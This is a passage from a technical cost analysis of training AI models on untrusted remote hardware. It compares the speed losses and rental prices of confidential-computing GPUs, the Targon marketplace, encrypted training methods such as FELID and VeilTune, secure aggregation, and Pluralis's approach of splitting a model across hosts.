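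In a check against a real protected H100, the emulation's running times differed by an average of 1.3% for language models and by up to 16% for image models. The check used only one GPU, so it could not test the emulated exchange of gradients between GPUs, which caused most of the slowdown.

### Training measurements on real GPUs

The missing feature had arrived by March 2026, when the cloud company Corvex (2026) announced that it was running B200 servers with encrypted links between the GPUs. Asad and Grunseid published their measurements in June. They work at Confidential.ai, a confidential computing company, so they have an interest in showing that the technology is fast. But their method was careful. They ran each job on the same server of eight B200s with protection on and off, and restarted the machine between runs after finding that leftover processes had distorted an early result.

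| Training job on eight B200s | Seconds per step, unprotected | Seconds per step, protected | Added time | e_conf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense model, 41 billion weights, 16-bit | 13.95 | 15.8 | 13% | 0.88 |
| Dense model, 41 billion weights, 8-bit (FP8) | 14.5 | 18.0 | 24% | 0.81 |
| Mixture-of-experts model, 43 billion weights | 2.16 | 2.40 | 11% | 0.90 |

A dense model uses all its weights for every token, while a mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its parts. The eight GPUs split every layer of the dense model between them and had to combine their results each time. With the mixture-of-experts model, they had to send each token to the right GPU. Asad and Grunseid attribute the whole slowdown to these encrypted transfers between GPUs.

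The 8-bit result is harder to interpret. Training with 8-bit numbers should be faster than 16-bit training, but here it was slightly slower even without protection, so the software was probably not well tuned for it. Better tuning might not reduce the percentage lost to protection, because communication would take up a larger share of each step if the arithmetic were faster. Rahman's cost model assumes 8-bit training, so 0.81 is a more cautious choice than 0.88.

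Verma and Drean measured larger losses in fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. They work at Tinfoil, which sells inference on protected GPUs. When they updated all the weights, throughput fell by 18% for a 31-billion-weight model on eight H200s and by 21% for a 70-billion-weight model on eight B300s. It fell by 30–32% with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. LoRA does less arithmetic, so fixed overheads take up a larger share of its running time. The results for full fine-tuning are therefore the better guide to training a model from scratch.

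The two companies also disagree about the cause. Verma and Drean attribute the loss partly to sending commands and copying data between the processor and the GPU, which better software could reduce. Asad and Grunseid say their 10–13% loss is a minimum set by the hardware, which software cannot remove. The tests used different models, GPUs and training software, and Verma and Drean ran each job only once per setting, so the results do not settle the question. But a company that sells protected computing has little reason to exaggerate the slowdown, which makes the losses of 18% and 21% more credible.

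### Inference figures are lower

Sellers usually advertise the slowdown for inference, which is smaller than the slowdown for training. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* claims up to 98% of unprotected performance. It reports measured throughput losses of 1.0% to 7.5% on B300s, depending on the number and length of simultaneous requests, and gives no figures for training. Asad and Grunseid report losses of 1–3% for well-configured inference.

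Academic results for a single H100 are in a similar range. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) measured throughput losses of 4–8%, which shrank as the GPU processed more text at once. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) measured waiting time rather than throughput, and found that users waited 21–30% longer for responses.

Poorly adapted software can slow down much more. With a standard version of one inference program, Asad and Grunseid measured losses of 34–39% on a single B200. The program had to wait for each new token to be copied back to the processor before it could schedule the next step. Moving that copy to a separate thread, along with other changes, cut the loss to under 1% in a test with another model. NVIDIA advertises protection that needs no code changes. That may be true for getting a model to run, but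 running it fast may still require them.

Ordinary training does not generate text one token at a time, so neither the 1–3% nor the 34–39% applies directly. Reinforcement learning is an exception, because the model has to generate large amounts of text to learn from.

### Why the emulation gave such different results

The emulation probably made encryption much slower than it is on a B200. Lee and colleagues ran the encryption as ordinary programs on the GPUs, and they acknowledge that NVIDIA may use dedicated circuits instead. Part of the authentication also has to run in sequence, which GPUs do poorly. They reduced this problem by dividing the data into many separately authenticated pieces, but the overhead was still high.

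Their language models also did very little arithmetic between gradient exchanges. GPT-2 XL processed only one text per GPU in each step because memory was limited. The amount of gradient data depends on the model's size, not the amount of text, so a larger batch would have meant more computation for the same amount of encryption. Asad and Grunseid's dense model, by contrast, computed for about 14 seconds per step.

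A rough calculation suggests that well-implemented encryption would cause far less than the 41.6-fold slowdown in the emulation. Without protection, exchanging gradients took at most 2.6% of GPT-2 XL's running time. Asad and Grunseid found that real encryption makes small messages about four times as slow and slows large ones much less. If every exchange took four times as long, each training step would lengthen by about 8%, plus the time added to commands.

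So the emulation's slowdown factors are not a good guide to current hardware, but some of its other findings probably still apply. In the emulation, fewer and larger exchanges reduced the slowdown from protection, and spreading a model over more GPUs increased it. Asad and Grunseid saw the second effect in inference, with a performance loss of about 3% on eight GPUs and 1.5% on four.

A reasonable range for e_conf is 0.79 to 0.90 for training on one eight-GPU server. Both figures come from companies that sell confidential computing, and an independent group still needs to repeat the measurements. Confidential computing also disables NVIDIA's tools for timing and profiling GPU work, to stop them from leaking secrets. That would make it harder for a developer to tune its training software, and none of these percentages include that effect.

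### Traffic between servers

None of these studies measured protected training across several servers. In an unprotected cluster, network cards can read and write GPU memory directly through GPUDirect RDMA. Asad and Grunseid report that protected mode blocks this feature. Data moving between GPUs on different servers must then pass through both servers' processors, using the slow encrypted copy path at each end. Lee and colleagues expect the processor's encryption to become the main bottleneck once training extends beyond one server.

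The loss could be substantial at a site with many servers. Suppose each server takes about 40 seconds per training step, as in the Covenant-72B run, but all the servers at the site combine their gradients after every step. With many servers, each one must send and receive nearly twice the size of the gradients, which is about 290 GB in 16-bit numbers, or 36 GB for each of its eight GPUs.

| Path for each GPU | Time to send | Time to send and receive in turn |
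|---|---|---|
| Unprotected, 400-gigabit network card (50 GB/s) | 0.7 s | 1.5 s |
| Protected, 10 GB/s | 3.6 s | 7.3 s |
| Protected, 3.5 GB/s | 10 s | 21 s |

At 10 GB/s, the exchange would take 9–18% as long as the 40-second step. Software could reduce the added delay by sending gradients while the GPUs are still computing. But if the site divided the same batch among more servers, each step would be shorter and the exchange would take up a larger share of it. This estimated slowdown would add to the measured losses within each server.

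This complicates the choice of site size. Each of the seven large sites based on Rahman's model would need about 32 eight-GPU servers, and protection would slow the traffic between them. Single-server sites, like those in the Covenant run, avoid that traffic, but a large run using them would need many more copies of the model and lose more learning.

### TDISP and newer hardware

The TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP) is a standard intended to let data bypass the bounce buffer. It lets a confidential virtual machine check a device, such as a GPU or network card, and admit it to the protected area. The device can then read and write the machine's protected memory directly, while hardware encrypts the data on the connection. This general approach is called TEE-I/O. If both the GPU and the network card support TDISP, they can also exchange data directly again.

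Parts of TEE-I/O exist, but there is no sign yet of a complete system for training. Intel has announced its version, TDX Connect, for its Xeon 6 processors and says NVIDIA plans to support TEE-I/O. Asad and Grunseid reported in June 2026 that the necessary hardware and driver support was not shipping for their server, even though it had a Xeon 6 processor. The same month, Verma and Drean were still waiting for support in the Linux kernel and other software.

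NVIDIA (2026) announced on 31 May that Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, was ramping into full production. NVIDIA says confidential computing on Rubin covers a whole rack of 72 GPUs and 36 processors, including the links between them, and runs at close to unprotected speed. If that is right, a site could grow from 8 to 72 GPUs before its training traffic had to go through network cards. But NVIDIA has not backed the claim with training measurements, and its product page does not mention TDISP or direct network access to GPU memory. Owners of single servers or small groups of older GPUs would not benefit either way.

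NVIDIA also offers a "bare-metal" form of confidential computing, in which the developer controls a dedicated server without a separate virtual machine. It is meant for AI companies that want to prevent the infrastructure provider from accessing their models. Its effect on training speed is unknown.

### How network and protection losses combine

The slow copy path matters much less between sites with low-communication training. A compressed update in the Covenant-72B run was about 2 GB, so copying it from the GPUs to the processor at 10 GB/s would take 0.2 seconds, less than 0.02% of the 20 minutes the servers computed between updates. Copying the other participants' updates, about 38 GB in total, to the GPUs would add 3.8 seconds.

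Even without compression, the delay would be tolerable. A full set of changes to 72.7 billion weights takes up 145 GB in 16-bit numbers. Copying them would take 14.5 seconds at 10 GB/s (1.2% of the 20 minutes) or 42 seconds at 3.5 GB/s (3.5%). Dividing the copy among a server's eight GPUs, each with its own encrypted path, would make it up to eight times faster.

Infrequent updates don't reduce the traffic inside each server, because its GPUs still have to exchange data in each of the 30 training steps. With an e_conf of 0.88, those steps would take 22.7 minutes instead of 20. The extra 2.7 minutes are about 40 times the four seconds needed to copy the compressed updates.

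| Part of a Covenant-style round | Unprotected | Protected, estimated |
|---|---|---|
| 30 training steps inside the server | 20 min | 22.7 min |
| Transfers over the internet | 70 s | 70 s |
| Encrypted copies between processor and GPUs | negligible | 4 s |
| Whole round | 21.2 min | 24.0 min |

The whole round therefore runs at 88% of its unprotected speed, almost exactly what the effective-price formula gives by multiplying e_sync by e_conf. The formula overstates the slowdown when links are slow, because protection does not lengthen the time spent waiting for the internet. On a 300-megabit connection, where the same servers would compute only about 53% of the time, protection would slow the round by about 7% instead of 12%. Multiplying is still correct for the learning lost to infrequent updates, because that loss wastes the same share of the computing at any speed.

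These losses leave little of the price advantage. At the central price ratio of 0.7, distributed training needs an e_sync of at least 0.80 to break even if e_conf is 0.88, and at least 0.89 if e_conf is 0.79. This assumes that interruptions are no worse than in the cluster, that the cluster has no extra security costs and that protected GPUs rent for the same price as unprotected ones. The rough e_sync estimate for Covenant-72B was 0.81, so with protection its effective price would be between 2% below and 9% above the cluster's. For Rahman's seven large sites, with an efficiency of 0.60, the effective price would be at least 30% above the cluster's, before counting the slower traffic between servers.

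## Renting protected GPUs from independent hosts: Targon

Those estimates assume that a protected GPU rents for the same price as an unprotected one. Targon, a marketplace that Manifold Labs runs on the Bittensor network, offers a way to check this because it rents out GPUs inside TEEs on independent hosts' machines. Patidar, Bindra and colleagues (2026) describe how it works in *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel® TDX and Encrypted CVMs*. Four of them work at Manifold Labs and two at Intel, so their white paper is a sellers' account. It contains no speed measurements or results from outside security testers.

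### How a host joins

The host turns on TDX, Intel's TEE feature, in the server's startup settings and installs the required software. Manifold then places a locked virtual machine on the server:

1. Manifold's software copies a standard Linux system, encrypts the copy with a new random key, and calculates the measurement that an unaltered copy should report when it starts.
2. It stores the key and the expected measurement with a key broker, a service that releases keys only if certain checks succeed.
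3. The host downloads the encrypted machine and starts it. A small startup program sends the broker a signed TDX report.
4. Intel's attestation service checks the signature, and the broker compares the measurements. If both are correct, the broker releases the key and the machine finishes starting.
5. About every 72 minutes, a validator sends the machine a new random number. The machine must return a fresh report that includes this number and NVIDIA's own report on the GPUs. If it fails, it gets no more work.

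The broker also ties each virtual machine to the host's internet address, so the host cannot copy the disk and start the machine elsewhere. If the address changes for any reason, nobody can open that virtual machine again, and the developer loses anything stored only there.

Patidar and colleagues say that a customer has to trust Intel and NVIDIA but does not have to trust the hosts, their software, the validators or the network. They put Manifold in neither group, but Manifold builds the virtual machine and generates the machine's key, and the white paper calls the key broker both Intel's and Targon's. The developer of a closed model would therefore have to trust Manifold as well, or add its own attestation and keys.

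### Who the hosts are

The white paper says that hosts are anonymous and that Manifold does not verify them, but the entry requirements suggest that most are professionals. Targon's *SN4 Mining Setup* gives an example in which a host needs at least eight H200s or B200s. TAO Daily's *How Targon Supply Portal Could Reshape How Compute Gets Monetized* says hosts must be able to change the server's startup settings, which probably rules out many people who rent servers and sublet them. It also describes a managed route in which the host submits a profile of its hardware, so Manifold probably knows more about some hosts than about others.

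Manifold also wants to put protected GPUs in private homes. Targon has a waiting list for the Tower Pro, a machine that owners can rent out when they are not using it. Prices range from $57,500 with RTX 5090 gaming cards to $305,900 with H200s, so few households are likely to buy one.

### The surcharge for protection

The surcharge for protection is clearest at a hyperscaler such as Google Cloud, where the seller and the chip stay the same. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM pricing* lists an extra $0.98 an hour for each H100, plus small fees for processor cores and memory. For a machine with one H100, 26 virtual cores and 234 gigabytes of memory, the surcharge is about $1.10 an hour, or $0.44 on spot. IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* (2026) gives Google's ordinary price as $11.06 an hour per H100, so protection adds 10%. The protected machine is also slower, so with an e_conf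 of 0.88, the same work costs 25% more than it would without protection.

Smaller sellers charge far less than Google even with protection included. Phala's *GPU TEE Marketplace* lists protected H100s at $3.08 on demand and $2.38 reserved, and H200s at $5.50 and $4.40. Targon's *Inventory* gives $2.49 for an H200 as an example, not a live quote. Dragonfly Asset Management's *Targon* (2026), an investment report, gave a similar price of $2.40 in May. Dragonfly may own Targon tokens.

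| Protected offer | Price per GPU-hour | Unprotected comparison | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, Google Cloud, on demand | $12.16 | $11.06, same seller | +10% |
| H100, Phala, on demand | $3.08 | $3.92, Sarı's median | −21% |
| H100, Phala, reserved | $2.38 | $3.26, Sarı's reserved median | −27% |
| H200, Phala, on demand | $5.50 | $4.61, Sarı's median | +19% |
| H200, Targon, example price | $2.49 | $4.61, Sarı's median | −46% |

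Prices for the same chip vary enough between sellers to hide a 10% surcharge for protection, so the negative figures do not mean that protection saves money.

Targon's price is probably too low to last. In Targon's example, it aims to pay hosts $2.90 an hour for each H200, and at most $3.50. Hosts earn this as long as the GPU is online and passes Targon's checks. If Targon paid those rates while charging customers $2.49, it would pay out at least 41 cents more than it took in for each GPU-hour, even if every GPU were always in use. Newly issued tokens would cover the difference, as they did for Covenant-72B's participants.

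The next table applies the effective-price formula to these prices. It uses an e_sync of 0.81, the rough estimate for Covenant-72B, and an e_conf of 0.82, from Verma and Drean's test on H200s. The cluster prices are Sarı's median reserved price for the H100 and the dedicated price implied by CCIR's April data for the H200.

| Protected offer | Cluster price | Price ratio | Effective price (cluster = 1) |
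|---|---|---|---|
| H100, Phala reserved, $2.38 | $3.26 | 0.73 | 1.10 |
| H100, Phala on demand, $3.08 | $3.26 | 0.94 | 1.42 |
| H200, Targon example price, $2.49 | $4.78 | 0.52 | 0.78 |
| H200, Targon's target pay for hosts, $2.90 | $4.78 | 0.61 | 0.91 |
| H200, Phala reserved, $4.40 | $4.78 | 0.92 | 1.39 |

Targon is the only seller here whose protected GPUs would cost less than a cluster, by 22% at its example price and by 9% if customers paid what hosts receive. But for a developer who could get a cluster at the Chinese price of about $3.40 on a four-to-five-year contract, Targon's effective price would be 10% to 28% higher than the cluster's.

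### What the TEE requirement excludes

Manifold Labs' *Announcing TargonOS* (2026) acknowledges that requiring TDX limits the network to a small fraction of the world's computing power. The white paper calls for a fifth-generation Intel Xeon processor or a newer Xeon 6, and a GPU such as the H100, H200 or B200. Edgeless Systems' *Prepare a bare-metal instance*, a guide to similar software, lists the same two Intel generations. Many H100 servers, including NVIDIA's DGX H100, have fourth-generation Xeons, so their owners may not qualify even though their GPUs do. Manifold Labs' *Targon v7* also lists AMD's equivalent of TDX, called SEV-SNP, but Targon's current installer will not run unless the server has TDX switched on.

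The machines that remain cost more per hour, but not always more per unit of computing power. Dragonfly puts Targon's RTX 4090 at $0.45 an hour. At the card's training speed, that is $2.72 for 1,000 TFLOP/s for an hour, compared with $2.43 for a protected H200 at $2.40 an hour. Older data-center chips are not cheaper for their speed either. GPU Cost's *RunPod gpu rental pricing* (2026) lists the A100 at $1.49 an hour and the H100 at $3.29 on the same cloud, which makes the A100 about 44% more expensive for its speed.

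A developer who rents cheap H100s from a host that cannot offer protection has to change suppliers as well as pay for the feature, so the price rises by much more than Google's surcharge. Lium's H100s cost $1.79 in November, and Phala's protected ones cost 33% more when reserved and 72% more on demand. Some clouds cannot offer the feature yet. Hyperstack's *Hardware & GPUs*, for example, still describes confidential computing as under development.

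In March, Manifold announced a cheaper Community Tier that would bring back some of the excluded hardware. It would accept almost any machine with a TPM, a small security chip found in most computers of the last decade. Targon's *Compute Resources* already lists RTX 4090s for rent. A TPM can be used to check whether a host has changed the operating system, but it does not encrypt memory while the machine is working. The developer of a closed model could not safely use this tier, since Manifold concedes that a highly sophisticated attacker with physical access might extract data from memory.

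### Hosts with physical access

TDX reduces that risk but does not remove it. Researchers with physical access to the machine have defeated processor TEEs, including Intel's and AMD's. Intel and AMD say TDX and SEV-SNP protect against the host's software and administrators, but both companies exclude such physical attacks from the guarantee. NVIDIA's protection encrypts data on its way to the GPU and confirms that the GPU is genuine and in protected mode. It depends on the processor's TEE, because the keys and weights pass through the processor first.

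The white paper does not settle the matter. Patidar and colleagues assume a hostile host with full physical control of the machine, but they also assume that Intel's and NVIDIA's protection works correctly, and they exclude hardware attacks outside the two companies' own threat models. Dragonfly quotes Robert Myers, a co-founder of Manifold, as saying that even a device with direct access to memory would not get a host into the virtual machine. His claim concerns simple physical attacks, which the Confidential Computing Consortium also counts as covered, and does not extend to sophisticated ones. Regular attestation helps little because it checks the hardware and software but not who has access to the room.

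The risk also grows with the number of hosts. In ordinary data-parallel training, each host has a full copy of the weights, so one successful attack is enough to steal them. If each of the 34 sites in Rahman's main case had an independent 1% chance of losing the weights, the chance that at least one site would lose them is 29%.

Defenders of confidential computing reply that physical attacks take skill and time with the machine. They add that a data center with guards, cameras and known staff makes these attacks much harder, and that chipmakers can strengthen future processors. These arguments are reasonable, but secure data centers and new processors both raise the price of compute.

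Prices at RunPod, a GPU cloud, suggest what vetting costs. Its Secure Cloud uses established data centers, and its Community Cloud uses independent hosts. In GPU Cost's June figures, the large-cluster version of the H100 costs $3.29 on Secure Cloud and $1.99 on Community Cloud, a premium of 65%. For the slower version that plugs into an ordinary server slot, the premium is 20%. Part of the premium pays for better reliability, so it overstates the cost of security alone. But relative to Sarı's reserved median of $3.26, choosing vetted hosts raises the large-cluster version's price ratio from 0.61 to 1.01, which eliminates the discount even before accounting for any slowdown.

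A developer could lower the price by signing longer contracts with vetted hosts. But those hosts would be the same kind of company that could supply a whole cluster, so the developer would have little reason to spread the run across several of them. Better processors would not restore the discount quickly either, because a fix that needs new chips would not reach the older servers that make remote computing cheap.

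### Single machines and larger training runs

These sellers mainly offer protected GPUs one machine at a time. Targon allows up to eight GPUs per virtual machine, and its dedicated physical servers are not confidential. Phala lists up to eight H200s or B300s but only one or two H100s, and arranges larger clusters on request. Google's protected H100 machine has a single GPU, according to Google Cloud's *From clicks to clusters*, so its 10% surcharge applies to a product poorly suited to large-scale training. None of them advertises a standard price for protected servers joined by a fast network.

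Low-communication training can work without such a network. A developer could rent one eight-GPU virtual machine from each of many hosts and exchange updates over the internet, as in the Covenant-72B run. Targon already links its machines through an encrypted network. A host can still switch its server off, which the white paper's threat model does not cover. The run would lose only the work of the current round, because the other servers have the same shared weights.

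Memory is a harder limit. Eight H200s have 1,128 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 70 billion weights at 16 bytes each, before counting intermediate results. Eight B300s could hold about 144 billion weights. The ideal size for a run of 10^25 FLOP is about 420 billion weights, so the developer would have to train a smaller model or split each copy across several hosts.

The service is also immature. Targon's *Virtual Machines* describes the confidential machines as a beta product that may be out of stock or lose data, and they do not support separate storage volumes. The guide also lists the A100 as a GPU for confidential computing, although the white paper requires newer chips, so a developer should rely on the attestation report rather than the product list.

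How many protected GPUs Targon could supply is unclear. Its example of payments to hosts uses targets of at most 96 H200s and 16 B200s, while Dragonfly reports more than 1,500 H200-class nodes, used mainly for inference. The network may once have been larger. Manifold Labs' *Targon v6.2.1* (July 2025) put the budget for hosts at about $3,000 per payment interval, enough to pay for roughly 1,000 H200s at $2.50 an hour if the interval was also 72 minutes.

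With 96 H200s at 35% utilization and the efficiencies used above, a run the size of Covenant-72B's would take about eight months, and a run of 10^25 FLOP would take about 14 years. With 1,500 H200s, the larger run would take about 11 months, or longer counting the extra learning losses from using nearly 190 separate servers.

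## Training on encrypted data and weights

Cryptography can protect a model without any trust in the host's hardware, but it slows training far more than a TEE does. The two recent experiments priced here, one for each main method, fine-tuned small language models. Neither came with a running time for the same job without encryption. The rough estimates below suggest that encryption made the fine-tuning between 3,000 and 2 million times slower. At those speeds, the electricity alone would cost more than renting an ordinary cluster.

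### Homomorphic encryption: FELID

In *FELID*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a two-layer model in the style of BERT, an early Google language model, on encrypted text. They froze the roughly 14 million weights in its layers, trained only a small set of added weights (a LoRA adapter), and tested the result on three standard language tasks. One training step on 16 texts of 128 tokens each took 650.6 seconds on a single H200 GPU.

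The data owner encrypts the texts and uploads them, and the host then does the computation alone. The encryption settings imply an upload of about 0.65 GB per step, roughly 100 times the size of the unencrypted numbers. Uploading that would take 26 seconds at 200 megabits per second, so a slow connection hardly matters.

About 60% of the time went into refreshing encrypted numbers, and another 36% went into matrix arithmetic. Each multiplication adds noise, and in this setup a number can go through only about 12 multiplications in a row before the noise ruins it. The host has to refresh the number before then by running a long calculation, called bootstrapping, that removes noise without decrypting anything. Each step needed 919 of these refreshes.

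The encryption also supports only addition and multiplication, so polynomials have to stand in for every other function. Rho, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Encryption-Friendly LLM Architecture*, whose model design FELID adopts, approximate the exponential function like this:

exp(x) ≈ (1 + x/2^k)^(2^k)

This needs one addition and k squarings, after scaling x by a fixed constant. They also replaced softmax, the function that normally weighs the words of a text against each other, because it requires a division and a search for the largest value. Their substitute took 1.44 seconds instead of 8.99. FELID computes some of these functions during the refreshes, so the 60% includes some of that computation. Encryption reduced accuracy only slightly, from an average score of 0.750 to 0.746.

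The unencrypted time has to be estimated. With frozen weights, a training step takes about 4 FLOP per weight per token, or 1.2 × 10^11 FLOP here. An H200 at 35% utilization would finish that in 0.34 milliseconds, which makes the encrypted version 1.9 million times slower. A job this small would probably keep the GPU less busy, and at a tenth of that utilization the encrypted version would be 190,000 times slower. The 1.9 million figure is the better guide to a large training run, because its GPUs stay busy.

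Larger models do more matrix arithmetic for each nonlinear function, so refreshes might take a smaller share of their time. The method would still be too slow, because FELID's matrix arithmetic alone took about 690,000 times as long as the whole unencrypted step would take at 35% utilization.

### Multi-party computation: VeilTune

*VeilTune* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trained an adapter for RoBERTa-large, a language model with about 300 million weights in its 24 layers. The main task was to classify sentences as positive or negative after seeing 32 labelled examples. Training ran on two servers, each with one A100, connected by a 3-gigabit link. Each step took 59.6 seconds and 25.9 GB of communication per server, so the full 150 steps took 2.5 hours and 3.9 TB per server. The trained model was 86.4% accurate, compared with 86.7% for unencrypted training.

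Each server holds one share of every secret number. The servers can add these numbers without contacting each other, but they must exchange messages once to multiply two of them and several times to compare them. Nonlinear functions require many multiplications and comparisons. One such function, GELU, accounted for 15.3 of the 25.9 GB.

This makes the method very sensitive to the network. When Xie and colleagues reduced the link to 200 megabits per second and raised the round-trip delay from 0.8 to 40 milliseconds, a step took 664 seconds, 11 times as long. Most of that time went to sending data. If half of the 25.9 GB goes in each direction, sending it takes about 518 seconds, while the delays from roughly 1,200 rounds of messages add at most 48. Over a home connection with an upload speed of 60 megabits per second, each step would take about half an hour and the run three days. *Privacy-Preserving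 Detection of Rare Disease-Associated Cell Subsets via Secure Multi-Party Computation* (2026) reports that training time rose from about 1,200 to 2,700 seconds when the link dropped from 5 gigabits per second to 1 with the delay unchanged.

Low-communication training cannot fix this, because the servers have to communicate in the middle of each calculation, not just between training steps.

The developer also cannot simply put the servers next to each other. *Beyond Latency* (2026) treats long-distance links as the normal case because it is hard to guarantee that servers in one place, perhaps under one provider, will not collude. On an anonymous marketplace, one person could also own both machines. VeilTune also relies on a third party to supply random numbers in advance, and this party must not collude with either server.

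Without encryption, one A100 at 35% utilization would need about 4 milliseconds per step. Encryption multiplies the GPU time, counting both GPUs, by about 30,000 on the fast link and 330,000 on the slow one, or by a tenth of that if the unencrypted job used its GPU poorly. These multiples would be higher if the data owner had not run the first 16 layers unencrypted.

*Federated Inference* (2026) measured slowdowns of 50 to 200 times for inference, excluding network traffic. VeilTune assumes that both servers follow the protocol, and protecting against cheating adds more overhead. In *MOZAIK* (2026), a version with that protection ran up to 100,000 times slower than unencrypted inference.

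### Hiding the data without hiding the weights

Neither experiment does everything a closed developer needs. FELID encrypts the data and the adapter, but the host computes with the original model's weights unencrypted. VeilTune starts from a public model. Rho and colleagues state that their approach does not address the theft of model weights.

A scheme that hides the training data can still leak the trained weights. In some earlier methods, the data owner sees intermediate results that depend on the other party's adapter. Xie and colleagues used such results from one batch of 32 texts to build a copy that agreed with the original adapter on 99.2% of test inputs. The attack was easier because the base model was public, so only the small adapter had to be reconstructed.

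Encrypting the weights as well slows training further. In tests by Rho and colleagues, multiplying two encrypted matrices took 4.6 times as long as multiplying an encrypted matrix by an unencrypted one. For multi-party computation, *SecP-Tuning* (2025) reports that updating all of RoBERTa-large's weights while keeping them secret took 65.9 hours and 67 TB of communication on the same sentence task. That is about 26 times as long as VeilTune took, although the full update used older, general-purpose methods. With texts of 512 tokens, a single step required 971 GB of communication.

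In *GPU-Accelerated Non-Interactive Encrypted Neural Network Training with Batched Diagonal Packing*, Mihara (2026) trained a network of 6,832 weights to recognize handwritten digits while keeping the images, labels, weights and gradients encrypted. Ten passes over 4,800 images took 49 minutes on an RTX 4090 and gave 90.35% accuracy, compared with 90.41% without encryption. That is about 660,000 useful operations per second on a card with a peak of 165 trillion. Covenant-72B has ten million times as many weights. The scheme also leaves the network's design and training settings public, so it would not hide a developer's methods.

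### How cheap the GPUs would have to be

In the effective-price formula, e_conf is 1 divided by the slowdown. The table assumes no other losses and no extra security costs for the cluster. The cluster costs $2.40 per GPU-hour, April's midpoint for a one-year H100 contract. Electricity costs 7 cents an hour for a 700-watt GPU, at an assumed 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. All the slowdowns are estimates for methods that leave the base model unprotected.

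| Experiment | Slowdown | GPU-hours that $1 must buy to break even | Electricity alone (cluster's full price = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeilTune, fast link | 3,000–30,000 | 1,250–12,500 | 88–880 |
| VeilTune, slow link | 33,000–330,000 | 14,000–140,000 | up to 960–9,600 |
| FELID | 190,000–1.9 million | 79,000–790,000 | 5,500–55,000 |

Even at FELID's lower slowdown, a dollar would have to buy nine years of GPU time. No host could keep charging so little, because the price would not cover the electricity. If electricity costs 7 cents per GPU-hour, any method more than 34 times slower than unencrypted training costs more in electricity alone than the cluster charges in total. Halving the electricity price raises this limit only to 69 times. The table overstates VeilTune's electricity bill on slow links, because GPUs draw less power while they wait for data, but not by enough to matter.

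At FELID's lower slowdown, electricity for the 10^25 FLOP run would cost about $47 billion, compared with about $8.4 million for the run in a rented cluster.

### Encryption chips

Specialized chips could reduce the cost of homomorphic encryption. Intel demonstrated one, Heracles, in early 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *Intel's Heracles chip computes fully encrypted data without decrypting it*, Intel claims the chip runs basic encrypted operations 1,074 to 5,547 times as fast as a 24-core Xeon. The Stack's *Is fully homomorphic encryption cryptography's holy grail inching closer to mainstream use* gives a figure of about 5,000 times the speed of Intel's best processors.

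Those comparisons are with ordinary processors, but FELID already ran on a GPU. Mihara found that a GPU trained the encrypted network 48.7 times as fast as a desktop processor using 12 threads. If the same ratio held for Intel's Xeon, Heracles would be 22 to 114 times as fast as a GPU. This estimate is rough because the processors and software differ.

*WHET* (2026) describes a chip design that would run encrypted workloads 12.2 to 15.3 times as fast as existing software on a B200. A refresh would take less than a millisecond on this chip, compared with about 400 milliseconds in FELID's software on an H200. Much of the difference in refresh time comes from FELID's software, since a commercial library on an RTX 4090 needed 60 to 137 milliseconds in a comparison by Zhang and colleagues.

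At the central price ratio of 0.7, encrypted training breaks even only if it takes at most 1.43 times as long as unencrypted training, so FELID would have to run 133,000 to 1.3 million times faster.

| Assumed improvement over FELID | Gain | Speed-up still needed |
|---|---|---|
| Heracles, from Intel's claims | 22–114 times | 1,200–60,000 times |
| WHET, overall gain over a B200 | 12–15 times | 8,700–110,000 times |
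| WHET, if every operation sped up as much as the refresh | about 435 times | 300–3,100 times |

The last row uses the most favorable assumptions, and it still leaves a factor of at least 300. The table also assumes that an encryption chip would rent for the price of a GPU, although hardly any hosts own such a chip. Faster arithmetic would help even less with multi-party computation over slow links, which spends most of its time sending data.

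### Secure aggregation

Secure aggregation adds much less overhead because it protects only the step that combines the participants' updates. Each participant trains on unencrypted weights at full speed, splits its update into random shares, and sends one share to each of several servers. The servers add up the shares they receive and reveal only the total, so nobody sees an individual update. They can do this without the constant exchanges that slow VeilTune down.

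*Privacy-Preserving Federated Loss Exploration for Vision-Based Perception under Non-IID Data* (2026) reports that this took less than 30 seconds for a model with 1.7 million weights, if the servers followed the protocol. Doing it once per 20-minute round would add less than 2.5% to the running time, though a larger model would have far more numbers to share.

Secure aggregation suits hospitals or carmakers that want to train a model together without showing each other their data. A closed developer needs to keep its hosts from seeing anything, though it can safely see every update itself. Secure aggregation does not meet this need because it gives every host the complete model at the start of each round.

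## Splitting a model so that no host holds all of it: Pluralis

In the Covenant-72B run, every host had the whole model. Pluralis Research, a company that develops methods for training over the internet, gives each host only some of the layers. A host that copies its memory gets only a fragment of the model, even on a gaming card with no TEE. Alexander Long, the company's founder, told Fortune (2025) that most other projects make each computer download the entire model, which limits the model's size. Epoch AI sees the same advantage in splitting, because it lets GPUs with little memory take part.

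### How the parts train together

Pluralis divides the layers into consecutive stages and puts copies of each stage on several machines. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, describe how these machines train a model:

1. A coordinating program, called a trainer, sends a text to a machine in the first stage.
2. That machine runs its layers and returns the activations, its intermediate results. The trainer passes them to a machine in the next stage, and so on until the last stage calculates the error.
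3. The trainer goes back through the same machines in reverse order. Each one repeats its earlier calculation, works out the gradients for its own layers, and returns what the stage before it needs.
4. When a stage has processed 2,048 texts, each of its machines updates its own weights.
5. After every 20 updates, the machines in a stage average 5% of their weights in the background, taking a different 5% each time. This stops the copies from drifting apart.

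Trainers hold no weights and need no GPU.

### Compressing the activations

The activations are far too large to send quickly over an ordinary connection. In Pluralis-8B, a text of 4,096 tokens produces 4,096 × 5,120 numbers at each boundary between stages, or 671 megabits. Sending them takes 3.4 seconds at 200 Mbps, while a typical machine in the middle stages needs about 0.28 seconds to compute.

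Pluralis reduces this traffic by restricting what the layers can produce. Let X be the activations, with one row of d numbers for each token. Every layer may add only combinations of the same k directions, which form the columns of a shared matrix U. The sender transmits

C = (X − P) × U

where P depends only on the tokens and their positions, so both machines can calculate it. The receiver recovers X as C × Uᵀ + P, where Uᵀ is U with its rows and columns swapped. With d = 5,120 and k of about 51, C has a hundredth as many numbers as X, and sending it takes 0.03 seconds.

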